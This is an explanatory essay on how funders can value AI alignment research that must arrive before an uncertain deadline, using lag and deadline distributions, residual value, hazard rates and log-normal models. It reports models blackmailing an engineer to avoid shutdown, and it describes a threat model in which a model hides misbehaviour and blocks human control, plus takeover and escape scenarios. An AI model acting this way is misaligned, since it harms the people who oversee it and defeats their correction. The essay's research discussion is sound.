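# Valuing AI alignment research that must arrive before an uncertain deadline

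## Why the date of arrival can decide what research is worth

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, and to keep them doing so as they grow more capable. Many alignment researchers believe they are working against a deadline. Once AI systems are so powerful that humans could not undo a serious mistake, a method for preventing that mistake has little further use. To value a line of research, a funder therefore has to weigh when it might become usable against when that point might come, and nobody knows either date.

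The date of arrival does not decide what most research is worth. Two hypothetical projects, one in medicine and one in alignment, each take fifteen years from the first day of work to use in practice, instead of the ten years typical of both fields.

The medical project yields a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year from then on. Suppose the funder discounts future benefits by 3% a year, so that a life saved next year counts for slightly less than a life saved now. The five-year delay then reduces the treatment's total value by about 14%. People die waiting for the treatment, but most of its value remains, and a sixth year of delay would remove only about 3% of what is left.

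Suppose the alignment project yields a test that reveals whether an AI system is hiding its aims from its developers, but finishes in year fifteen instead of year ten. If systems beyond human control arrive in year twelve, the test would have had the full value its inventors hoped for in year ten, but has little or no value in year fifteen. If such systems arrive in year twenty, the delay makes no difference, and if they arrive in year eight, the project was too late even on schedule. A funder who saw a 60% chance that the deadline would still lie ahead in year ten, and a 45% chance in year fifteen, should expect the delay to reduce the project's value by a quarter, although in any single outcome the project loses either all of its value or none.

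The treatment has a discounted payoff: its value shrinks by a steady percentage for each year of delay. The test has a step payoff, with full value before the deadline and zero or nearly zero after it. Few real projects fit either pattern exactly. A vaccine for an epidemic that is already spreading has a payoff that partly resembles a step, and some alignment work may keep part of its value even if it is unfinished at the deadline. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that future AI researchers could continue even a hopelessly incomplete agenda.

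### What alignment researchers do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes alignment as developing AI systems that follow our goals without unintended or harmful behaviour. It thinks today's methods will probably not be enough for future systems. In a 2025 research agenda, its alignment team said it knew of no technical safeguard that stays reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

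In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that "alignment" names several distinct concepts, and that a measure that advances one can set back another. They attribute this tension partly to different views of how AI might do harm. Those views also affect deadlines, since a researcher who fears a sudden seizure of control and one who fears a slow erosion of human influence are unlikely to agree on when research would arrive too late.

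Applied alignment research repairs faults in systems that already exist. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers tried to train this behaviour out. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but misbehaviour on their tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well and seemed to carry over better to unfamiliar situations.

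According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Anthropic had a repaired product less than a year after the failure was published. Test scores are weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for later models, because Anthropic had trained those two on scenarios much like the test.

Foundational researchers begin with things that nobody yet knows how to define or explain. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to define precisely what it means for an AI agent to have a goal or a belief, and to work out how much of either an observer could recover from the agent's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, wants to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does by reasoning from its internal workings, instead of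 running it many times and counting the results. If this succeeded, developers could estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without ever having seen it happen, and then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

Much of what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs for its plan is still missing. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one staff member's account, lists the required parts, including a mathematical statement of which behaviour to reward. The staff member does not expect to be able to test techniques for that part for years. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He still thinks the work is an exceptionally good bet, because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI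 takeover. His 10% reflects doubts about both whether the approach can work at all and whether it can work in time. An outsider valuing ARC's agenda would have to estimate the two probabilities separately.

### Lags, deadlines and tails

A research lag is the time from the start of a piece of research, or from a stated early result, to its use in practice. A figure for a lag, such as the 17 years often quoted for medicine, means little unless both end points are stated. The blackmail repair took less than a year from the published failure to a released model, but the lag is far longer if counted from the first experiments in training language models on human feedback.

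The deadline is the uncertain date after which an alignment result can no longer affect the outcome it was meant to improve. Christiano describes one way this deadline could pass. Developers who catch a model misbehaving will penalise and retrain it, so a model that has learned above all to avoid penalties has a reason to keep people from noticing the misbehaviour and from regaining control. A very powerful and widely deployed model could probably prevent both permanently. A better training method would then be useless because nobody could apply it.

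The lag and the deadline are both distributions, meaning ranges of possible values with a probability attached to each value. The median is the value that the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below. The tails are the two ends of the distribution. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a forecast of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting advanced AI early. His median is about four years away, but he also sees a one in ten chance that it happens within a year and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 25, so the median alone is a poor summary of what he believes.

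The distribution of research lags is lopsided in the same way, because a lag cannot be shorter than zero but can last for decades. Its fast tail contains the unusually short lags, and its slow tail contains the unusually long ones.

### The claim about medians

The next two invented examples are whole agendas, each with many projects. Every project in the steady agenda takes 12 years. In the scattered agenda, a quarter of the projects take 5 years, half take 12, and a quarter take 25. The median lag is 12 years in both.

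| Share of full value that each agenda delivers | Steady agenda | Scattered agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted payoff, 3% a year | 70% | 69% |
| Step payoff, deadline in 6 years | 0% | 25% |
| Step payoff, deadline in 20 years | 100% | 75% |

A funder could treat the two agendas as interchangeable under a discounted payoff, but they are very different investments under a step payoff. If the deadline is six years off, all of the scattered agenda's value comes from its fast tail, and a funder who looked only at the median would have judged both agendas worthless. If the deadline is twenty years off, the scattered agenda loses a quarter of its value to its slow tail. If the funder thinks the two dates are equally likely, the agendas tie at 50%, and any change in those odds makes one agenda worth more than the other.

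The central claim is that when the benefits of research stop at an uncertain date, the median lag is a poor guide to the research's value, and the tails of the lag distribution matter more.

The size of the gap between the two agendas depends on the deadline, and the table exaggerates it by using two sharp dates. Ord's forecast is far more spread out. He puts the chance of transformative AI, by which he means roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, at about 1 in 5 within five years and at one half by 2038. On those figures, the chance that the deadline still lies ahead falls by about four percentage points a year for the first twelve years, so saving a year is worth about as much to a fast project as to a middling one. The steady agenda would keep 50% of its value and the scattered agenda between about 48% and 58%, depending on how likely the deadline is to be more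 than 25 years away. That gap is much smaller than the 25 points in the table. The tails matter most to people who expect the deadline well before the median lag has passed, since nearly all the value they can expect comes from projects that finish unusually fast.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument about timing grew out of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that direct research on a distant threat is usually better done later, when people can see the threat more clearly. Choosing a direction, training people and building a movement, however, are more valuable the sooner they happen. Experts' median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was then 2040, and Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less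 than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He acknowledged that some research might need to start early because its stages must be done in order, but he was least sure of this consideration.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accounted for uncertainty about when AI will arrive. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, so each extra year of work counts for more, and early scenarios deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify. He suggested a portfolio with separate efforts for early and late arrival. Using two simple models and rough estimates from a few colleagues, he found that work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable for its direct effect, but that work aimed at later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable if the main effect of work today is to attract more work.

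Both essays discuss when people should do the work, but neither puts a distribution on how long it then takes to become usable. Recent writing comes closer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each arrival date from the difference that work could make if that date were the true one, and finds that strategies with slow payoffs are worth most when AI arrives late. Ord's 2026 essay estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, so with a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. That is right if the book takes exactly five years, but if it might take three or nine, the calculation has to average over the possible lags as well as the possible deadlines.

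For an alignment agenda the valuation goes in this order:

1. Choose the payoff: decide whether a result loses value gradually or all at once, and how much of its value would survive the deadline.
2. Estimate the deadline as a distribution, after settling which event counts as the deadline.
3. Estimate the lag as a distribution, with both end points named, and estimate separately how many projects never reach use at all.
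4. Combine the two distributions into an arrival chance, the probability that the lag is shorter than the time left, and allow for AI progress that shortens both.
5. Compare agendas by how much value each would gain from more money or more people.

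## Deciding what a late result is still worth

A payoff function gives the value of a research result for each date it might arrive. Besides the discounted and step payoffs, a funder can choose a softened step, for results that keep part of their value after the deadline.

| Payoff | Value of a result that arrives after L years, as a share of its full value |
|---|---|
| Discounted, at a yearly rate d | 1/(1 + d)^L |
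| Step | 1 before the deadline, 0 after it |
| Softened step | 1 before the deadline, r after it |

Medical research is close to the discounted pattern. *Medical Research* (Buxton, Hanney and colleagues, 2008) compared the cost of publicly and charitably funded research in the UK with its economic benefits. According to *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011), each pound spent on cardiovascular research between 1975 and 2005 produced health gains equivalent to an income of 9 pence a year for ever, and gains to the wider economy added another 30 pence. The 9% health return assumes a lag of 17 years between the research and its benefit to patients. It rises to 13% with a lag of 10 years and falls to 6% with a lag of 25 years.

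Lengthening the lag from 10 to 25 years therefore cut the return by more than half, to 6%. That is still twice the 3% discount rate used earlier, so a funder with that rate would have been right to pay for the research even with the longest lag. Under a step payoff with a deadline in year 12, the same research would have had its full value with a lag of 10 years and none with a lag of 17 or 25.

The softened step needs two numbers. P is the arrival chance, which comes from combining the lag and deadline distributions. The residual value, r, is the fraction of full value that survives if the result is late. The result is worth 1 with probability P, and r with probability 1 − P, so:

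expected value = P + r(1 − P)

Setting r to 0 gives the plain step, in which a late result is worth nothing, and setting it to 1 makes the deadline irrelevant. Ord's estimate that a five-year book project keeps 80% of its value implicitly assumes r = 0. But in the same Forethought essay he says only that plans maturing after transformative AI are likely to be significantly disrupted. If a late book kept half its value (r = 0.5), the project would keep 90%.

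### What early arrival is worth

The funder's payoff from alignment research depends on whether the work is finished by the deadline, not on how early. A test that reveals an AI system's hidden aims prevents the same catastrophe whether its inventors finish it seven years before the deadline or one. A heart treatment, by contrast, helps seven more years' worth of patients if it is ready seven years sooner. While the date of the deadline is unknown, finishing alignment research sooner helps only because it raises the chance of being in time. Once a project is nearly certain to be in time, speeding it up further gains almost nothing.

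Early results are worth more if other work builds on them, which is why Ord thought some research might need an early start. Some alignment results are also useful before the deadline. For example, Anthropic's training against blackmail improved models that people were already using. Part of such a result's value falls gradually with delay, and the rest is lost all at once if the result misses the deadline, so a funder should value the two parts separately.

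### Which event is the deadline

Ord's "transformative AI" is a loose threshold, which he also describes as the point where AI has doubled the pace of technological progress. That is precise enough for planning a book, but planning an alignment agenda requires a more exact event, because different results stop being useful at different points.

Research that arrives just before an AI takeover is usually too late to help. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the real deadline is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, a developer has a superhuman AI system safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon release their own versions. In another, AI persuasion tools have made politics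 so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, and a technical solution might go unused even if one existed.

At least three events could serve as the deadline, and a fourth comes later:

- **Automated AI research.** AI systems begin to do most of the work of designing their successors. Tools for checking those AI researchers need to exist before developers start relying on them. In the plan that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, examine, each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe to deploy. A method that misses one generation could still help with the next, unless the agents already at work are misaligned.
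- **Lock-in of a training method.** A developer builds its data, tools and safety tests around one way of training, and may refuse to change it in the middle of a race. A better method could then be too late while humans are still fully in control.
- **Loss of human control.** Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, divides this into several cases. One AI system might be able to take over alone, or a group might be able to do so by coordinating. Many systems might also each grab some power without coordinating, over a short or a long period. The long version gives people more time to notice and correct each incident, so a result that arrives after the first few could still be valuable.
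- **Self-sufficient AI.** The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, uses this term for AI systems that run their own mines, factories and power plants, and could keep growing if all humans died. Until then, even AI systems that had seized power would need human labour, which might leave people some leverage.

Some of these dates depend on what developers do. A commenter on a 2026 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed below, distinguishes a time limit from a critical try. An approaching asteroid sets a time limit, and engineers can attempt as many interceptions as they have time for. Launching a superintelligence is a critical try because the launch may prevent any further attempt. A developer could in principle postpone the launch until a safety method was ready, so a funder should ask whether anyone would wait for the result.

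One agenda can face several of these deadlines. Suppose that 40% of the value of a test for hidden aims comes from checking AI systems that do research before a company relies on them, and 60% from checking later systems before humans lose control. If the test has a 30% chance of meeting the earlier deadline and a 50% chance of meeting the later one, its expected value is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 42% of the full value. A funder who considered only one deadline would estimate 30% or 50%. With many such deadlines, a result loses value gradually as it is delayed, which fits Kokotajlo's remark that human influence might decline over several years.

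### Handing unfinished work to AI researchers

In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov considers the period when AI systems can do research but people still direct them. He argues that people can direct AI researchers well only in areas they already partly understand. Even a very incomplete theory lets them ask for something specific, rather than rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. He has in mind agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they make decisions. Human researchers might take decades to make it practical, but Nesov does not assume that powerful AI will arrive late. Interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has nearer uses, so the case for it depends less on this argument.

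If the hand-off date is treated as the deadline, the residual value of an unfinished agenda is roughly a product of three factors:

1. the chance that someone assigns AI researchers to it;
2. the chance that they then finish it before humans lose control, in a form that people can recognise as correct;
3. the share of the final value that depended on the human head start.

With illustrative values of 50%, 40% and 50%, r is 0.1. Most of the objections to Nesov concern one of these factors.

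Replying to Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic argues that the leaders of AI companies, or the AI systems they defer to, will decide what an AI workforce studies, so a research agenda they do not respect will probably go nowhere. He thinks researchers with long-term agendas should therefore work on their credibility. John Wentworth disagrees, because outsiders can already use nearly the best models for their own research, and they will keep that access as long as one leading company sells it. Lucas Teixeira answers that companies whose AI speeds up their own research will keep most of their computing power for themselves. Thane Ruthenis adds that they may stop offering their best models to the public. He thinks that if progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could mean using a far weaker model.

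An agenda's structure matters too. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* recommends problems that many agents can work on at once, that divide into short tasks, and whose value is clear to company staff. Agent foundations is hard to work on in parallel because much of it depends on first solving a few central problems that nobody knows how to divide. The post suggests that the Alignment Research Center's work would be easier to justify to companies than some more obscure theories.

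Two experiments by Anthropic give some evidence on the value of a human head start, and it is mixed. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days refining published methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model and the strong model's best possible performance. After five more days, the AI researchers had recovered 97%. They made much more progress when each received a different hint than when they all began from the same place. But the hints were deliberately vague, and a detailed workflow made the results worse, so the human direction that helped did not take years of theory to provide.

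The other experiment gives Nesov's view more support. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on ten known faults and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. It mostly refined methods already popular in the research literature. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of its proposals used a single published technique. Published human work strongly shaped what Claude tried, so a field with nothing in print might get little attention. But Claude was building on working techniques, which are a much more useful starting point than fragments of theory.

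Both experiments had numerical scores to aim at. Anthropic chose the ten faults partly because public benchmarks for them existed. Even so, the best method from the earlier experiment gave no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that has no such score. Training AI systems to do research that wins human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Many individually sound results can also create false confidence if they share a hidden assumption. A developer might then deploy a misaligned system because the evidence for its safety looked convincing, and the handed-off agenda would have negative residual value.

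Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He expects AI to be most reliable where experiments or formal proofs can check its work, and he wants to use that work to help automate more conceptual research. Agent foundations contains plenty of mathematics, but a valid proof does not show that its definitions capture what people fear about AI. The hand-off argument is therefore probably weakest for the research that Nesov most wants to defend. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that AI must speed up alignment work as much as it speeds up development of more powerful systems, which is harder if some alignment methods are unsafe to test directly.

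Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, guesses that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. That corresponds to r = 0.1, though nobody has measured r for any agenda. He also suspects that theorists like the hand-off argument because it justifies what they already do, and he warns that a flawed theory could lead AI researchers astray.

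### After a loss of control

The hand-off argument assumes that people can still act on what AI researchers discover. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that there will be no second chance if a superintelligence escapes human control. One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander that could receive software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that aimed its antenna. Engineers could no longer reach the lander, so no later discovery about the fault could save it. France likewise learned in 1940 that German forces could get through the Ardennes quickly, but it fell before it could use the lesson. A misaligned superintelligence would be even harder to repair because it could resist.

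Carlsmith accepts that nobody learns from an existential catastrophe, but emphasises that people can learn from lesser failures, such as an AI system caught attempting a takeover, and that engineers sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, as with the moon landing. Much of the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay is about whether such lessons would be enough. The answer affects the chance of having a working method in time, but gives no reason to think a late one would be useful.

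Nesov and Yudkowsky can both be right, because residual value may be substantial after AI takes over research but close to zero after humans lose control. A funder who uses loss of control as the deadline should count research help from AI as a shorter lag, and should not also add it to r.

### How residual value changes the ranking

Suppose that ordinary discounting, with no deadline at all, values a quick agenda at 100 and a deep agenda at 160. The quick agenda has an 80% chance of arriving before the deadline, and the deep one 20%. Multiplying each discounted value by P + r(1 − P) gives:

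| Residual value r | Quick agenda | Deep agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 96 |
| 1 (the deadline has no effect) | 100 | 160 |

The quick agenda is clearly better when r is 0 or 0.1. The deep agenda overtakes it when r reaches about 0.44, and above that the ranking matches the one under ordinary discounting.

Residual value narrows the gap between two agendas that differ only in their chance of arriving in time, but it cannot reverse their order. With a deadline in six years, the steady agenda described earlier had no chance of arriving in time, and the scattered one had a 25% chance. At r = 0.1, the steady agenda is worth 10% of its full value and the scattered one 32.5%. At r = 0.5, they are worth 50% and 62.5%.

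The two agendas need not have the same residual value, r. If late work on the quick agenda were worthless, the deep agenda would need an r of at least 0.375 to match it. With Charbel-Raphaël's guess of 0.1, the deep agenda would be worth 45, compared with 80 for the quick one.

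## Calculating the chance that research arrives in time

Suppose Ord's book project has a 25% chance of taking three years to have an effect, a 50% chance of taking five, and a 25% chance of taking nine. According to the figures in his Forethought essay, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls by about four percentage points a year.

| Lag | Chance of this lag | Chance that the deadline is still ahead | Product |
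|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 88% | 22% |
| 5 years | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 9 years | 25% | 64% | 16% |
| Total | 100% | | 78% |

The book's chance of arriving in time is 78%, just two percentage points lower than with a fixed lag of five years. When this chance falls linearly as the lag grows, it depends only on the average lag, which is five and a half years here.

The result is different for an author who expects the deadline in about year four. Suppose she sees a 90% chance that the deadline is still ahead after three years, 20% after five, and 10% after nine. The chance that her book arrives in time is 22.5% + 10% + 2.5%, or 35%. If she had used only the median lag of five years, she would have estimated 20%. Most of the 35% comes from the chance that she finishes in three years.

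The third column of the table is a survival curve, S(t): the probability that the deadline has not passed after t years. With L for the lag and T for the time left to the deadline, the arrival chance is the average of the survival curve over the possible lags:

P(L < T) = Σ P(L = t) × S(t)

If the lag can take any value, the sum becomes an integral, but the reasoning is the same. The calculation assumes that L and T are independent, which is doubtful if AI progress shortens both. It also covers only projects that are eventually used. If half of all such books are never finished, the 78% becomes 39%.

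Engineers use the same formula to estimate the chance that a component will break, with stress in place of the lag and strength in place of the time left. Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength* gives the example of a component whose strength is close to 100 megapascals, under a stress that averages 50 but varies widely. The component fails about 14% of the time, which an engineer would miss by comparing only the averages, since its strength is about twice the average stress.

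### Deadlines as discount rates

The hazard rate is the chance that the deadline falls in the coming year, given that it has not fallen yet. If this rate stays at 8.3%, the survival curve falls by 8.3% of its current value each year, reaching a half after 8 years, a quarter after 16 and an eighth after 24.

Discounting at 9.1% a year gives the same figures, because 1/1.091 is 0.917, the share that survives each year. The match holds for every lag, so it also holds for the average over lags, however widely they are spread. A funder who discounts at 9.1% and ignores deadlines would therefore assign each agenda the same value as a funder who never discounts but faces this deadline under a step payoff.

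This is possible because a project's value, averaged over all the possible deadlines, declines smoothly as its finish date gets later, even though the project loses all its value if it misses the actual deadline.

Economists have long explained discounting in this way. According to *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011), Irving Fisher observed that people may value future rewards less because they could die before enjoying them. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, added this to the theory of saving by weighting the satisfaction from consumption at each future date by the chance of being alive then. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* presents a version in which people discount later years only because they may not live to see them.

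*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) illustrates the idea with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the berries before they ripen. If the crows arrive at a constant hazard rate r, berries that will be worth V when they ripen at time T are worth e^(−rT) × V to the blackbird now.

Government discount rates include a hazard rate too. The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a standard rate of 3.5% a year. Of this, 0.5 percentage points reflect a plain preference for having things sooner, 2 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, and 1 point covers catastrophic risk, such as a natural disaster that disrupts a project's benefits. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* explains that health benefits are discounted at only 1.5%, on the argument that growing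 wealth is not relevant to them. Catastrophic risk therefore makes up two thirds of the health rate.

Cotton-Barratt made the same connection for AI safety, comparing the chance that long preparations come to nothing with the catastrophe component of a discount rate. A funder who applies both the Treasury's rate and an AI deadline may therefore count some of the same risk twice.

A deadline can still differ from an ordinary discount rate in how fast value falls and in how that speed changes over time. For example, after 24 years the Treasury's allowance for catastrophe leaves 79% of a project's value, while a hazard rate of 8.3% a year leaves 12.5%.

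### When the hazard rate is unknown or changes

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that only a constant hazard rate gives a memoryless survival curve. With a constant rate, if the deadline has not arrived after ten years, the chance that it arrives in the next year is the same as it was at the start. Few forecasters would accept this for AI, because they are unsure how fast the field is moving and would learn something about its speed from ten years without the deadline arriving.

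Suppose a funder thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20% a year. If the rate were known to be 11%, the average of the two, the chance that the deadline is still ahead after 20 years would also be 11%. Because the rate is uncertain, the funder should instead average the two survival curves, which gives a 34% chance. If 20 years pass without the deadline, the hazard rate is almost certainly 2%, so the funder's estimate of the risk in the following year falls to about 2.5%.

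Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998) showed that uncertainty about the hazard rate leads to hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In the simplest case, the survival curve is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average of the hazard rates that the person considers possible. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) extends this result by matching each set of beliefs about the hazard rate to its own discount function. The usual exponential function corresponds to certainty about the rate.

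A deadline with a known date has the opposite shape: the hazard is zero until that date, and then the deadline is certain.

Dasgupta and Maskin study rewards whose timing is uncertain. In their example, a blackbird expects berries to ripen on a particular day, but they might ripen earlier. Suppose a research result is similarly due in year ten, with a 30% chance of coming early, spread evenly over the decade. If the deadline has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the result has a 45% chance of arriving before it, compared with 37% if the work always took exactly ten years.

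After five years with neither a result nor a deadline, the chance that the research arrives in time has risen to 64%, because at most five years of work remain. A project certain to take the full ten years would have a 61% chance at that point, so the possibility of finishing early adds 3 percentage points, down from 8 at the start.

Dasgupta and Maskin use this effect to explain why an animal might first choose a large, distant reward and later switch to a smaller, nearer one. The same switch can make sense for a funder who backed a slow agenda partly because it might finish early. After several years without an early success, some of the original case for the agenda no longer holds, even if nothing has gone wrong with the research.

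### Two log-normal distributions

To compare whole agendas, a funder needs a convenient way to describe both the time until the research arrives and the time until the deadline. The log-normal distribution is a common choice for durations. It is lopsided in the same way as research lags, and there is a plausible reason why project times might follow it. If many independent obstacles each multiply the time a project takes by some factor, the total tends towards a log-normal distribution.

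A lognormal distribution is defined by its median and by sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the outcomes' logarithms. About two thirds of outcomes lie within a factor of e^σ of the median. For example, a deadline with a median of 8 years and a σ of 0.8 has about a two in three chance of arriving in 3.6 to 17.8 years. It has a one in ten chance of arriving within 3 years and the same chance of arriving after more than 22.

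If L and T are independent and both log-normal, the arrival chance is:

P = Φ( ln(median T / median L) / √(σT² + σL²) )

Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x, where x is measured in standard deviations from the centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84%, Φ(−1) is 16%, and Φ(−2) is about 2%.

The formula follows from a short argument:

1. The research is in time if L is smaller than T, which is the same as saying that ln T − ln L is above zero.
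2. Both logarithms follow bell curves, so their difference does as well. It is centred on ln(median T / median L).
3. The spreads of independent quantities combine by their squares, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(σT² + σL²).
4. Dividing the centre by the standard deviation shows how far the centre lies above or below zero, and Φ converts that distance into a probability.

Goswami and Seal (2025), in *Stress-Strength Reliability Under Multivariate Log-Normal Setup and Its Application*, derive a more general version for engineers. It adds a term for stress and strength that tend to rise and fall together. The term is zero when the two are independent.

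*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on donations, uses a related model in which the date of AGI and the amount of money that safety research will need both follow log-normal distributions. Donors decide each decade how much to spend and how much to invest. With a median date for AGI of around 2050, as surveys suggested at the time, spending under the model's best plan peaks at about 3% of the donors' capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, spending starts at 5% a year.

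But the model assumes that money turns into finished research instantly, so donors can miss the deadline only by spending too little before it. They therefore cannot use the model to choose between an agenda that needs three years and one that needs thirty.

### A wide and a narrow agenda

Suppose two slow agendas each have a median lag of 24 years, and the deadline has a median of 8 years and a σ of 0.8.

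The middle half of the wide agenda's lags runs from about 14 to 44 years, similar to published lags in medical research. The middle half of a bell curve is 1.349 standard deviations wide, so σL = ln(44/14)/1.349, or 0.85. The narrow agenda has a σL of 0.3, so the middle half of its lags runs from about 20 to 29 years.

For the wide agenda, ln(8/24) is −1.10 and the combined spread is √(0.64 + 0.72), or 1.17. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.94, so the chance of arriving in time is Φ(−0.94), or 17%. For the narrow agenda, the combined spread is 0.85, so the chance is Φ(−1.29), or 10%.

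The next table compares these results with other ways in which value might fall with delay. The first three rows come from numerical integration because the log-normal distribution has no exact formula for its average discount factor (Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa, 2016, *On the Laplace Transform of the Lognormal Distribution*). The first row keeps the Treasury's 3.5% rate for all years, although the Treasury uses lower rates after year 30. The second row uses Sozou's hyperbolic curve.

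| How value falls with delay | Wide agenda | Narrow agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted at 3.5% a year, no deadline | 43% | 44% |
| Deadline with an unknown hazard rate, median year 8 | 28% | 25% |
| Deadline with a known, constant hazard rate, median year 8 | 19% | 14% |
| Log-normal deadline, median year 8 | 17% | 10% |
| Deadline fixed at year 8 | 10% | 0.01% |

A funder who compared only the medians, 24 and 8, would value both agendas at zero. With ordinary discounting, the narrow agenda is worth slightly more than the wide one. With any of the four deadlines, the wide agenda is worth more, and its advantage grows as the date of the deadline becomes more certain. If the date is fixed, the wide agenda is worth almost 800 times as much, mainly because the narrow one has almost no chance of arriving in time.

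A simplified comparison shows why the rows differ. In a log-normal distribution, a project is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than twice the median. We can approximate this by replacing a fixed lag of 24 years with an even chance of 12 or 48 years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a project that takes 24 years keeps 44% of its value. Halving the lag raises this to 66% and doubling it lowers it to 19%, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

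With the log-normal deadline, a project that takes 24 years has only an 8% chance of being in time. Halving that time raises the chance to 31%, a gain of about 22 points, while doubling it lowers the chance to about 1%, a loss of 7 points. The loss is smaller because a chance of 8% can't fall by more than 8 points.

Dividing the wide agenda's projects into four equal groups by speed shows where its 17% comes from:

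| Projects | Lag | Chance of being in time | Contribution to the 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | under 14 years | 48% | 12.1 points |
| Second quarter | 14 to 24 years | 16% | 3.9 points |
| Third quarter | 24 to 43 years | 5% | 1.1 points |
| Slowest quarter | over 43 years | under 1% | 0.2 points |

The fastest quarter of the projects supplies about 70% of the agenda's value. Abandoning the slower half would lower the arrival chance only from 17% to 16%. A funder deciding whether to support such an agenda should therefore look for evidence on how often similar research has finished within about 14 years. It makes almost no difference whether the slow projects typically take 30 years or 60.

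The narrow agenda's median lag would have to fall from 24 years to about 18 to match the wide agenda's chance of arriving in time, so the extra spread is worth about as much as a six-year cut in the median lag.

### When spread makes things worse

The effect of spread is reversed for quick agendas. With a median lag of 3 years and the same log-normal deadline, the arrival chance is 87% when σL is 0.3. Widening σL to 0.85 lowers the chance to 80%.

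A project that takes 3 years has an 89% chance of arriving in time. Halving that time adds 9 percentage points, but doubling it subtracts 25. With the wider spread of project times, the slowest quarter of projects, which take more than about five years, accounts for two thirds of late arrivals. If the deadline is fixed at year 8, widening the spread lowers the chance of arriving in time from 99.9% to 88%.

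In the log-normal model, more spread in the lag or in the time to the deadline moves the arrival chance towards 50%. If the median lag is longer than the median time to the deadline, the arrival chance is below 50%, and more spread raises it. If the median lag is shorter, the chance is above 50%, and more spread lowers it. If the two medians are equal, the chance is exactly 50% whatever the spreads are. The possibility of an unusually short lag therefore matters most for slow agendas, and the possibility of an unusually long one matters most for quick agendas.

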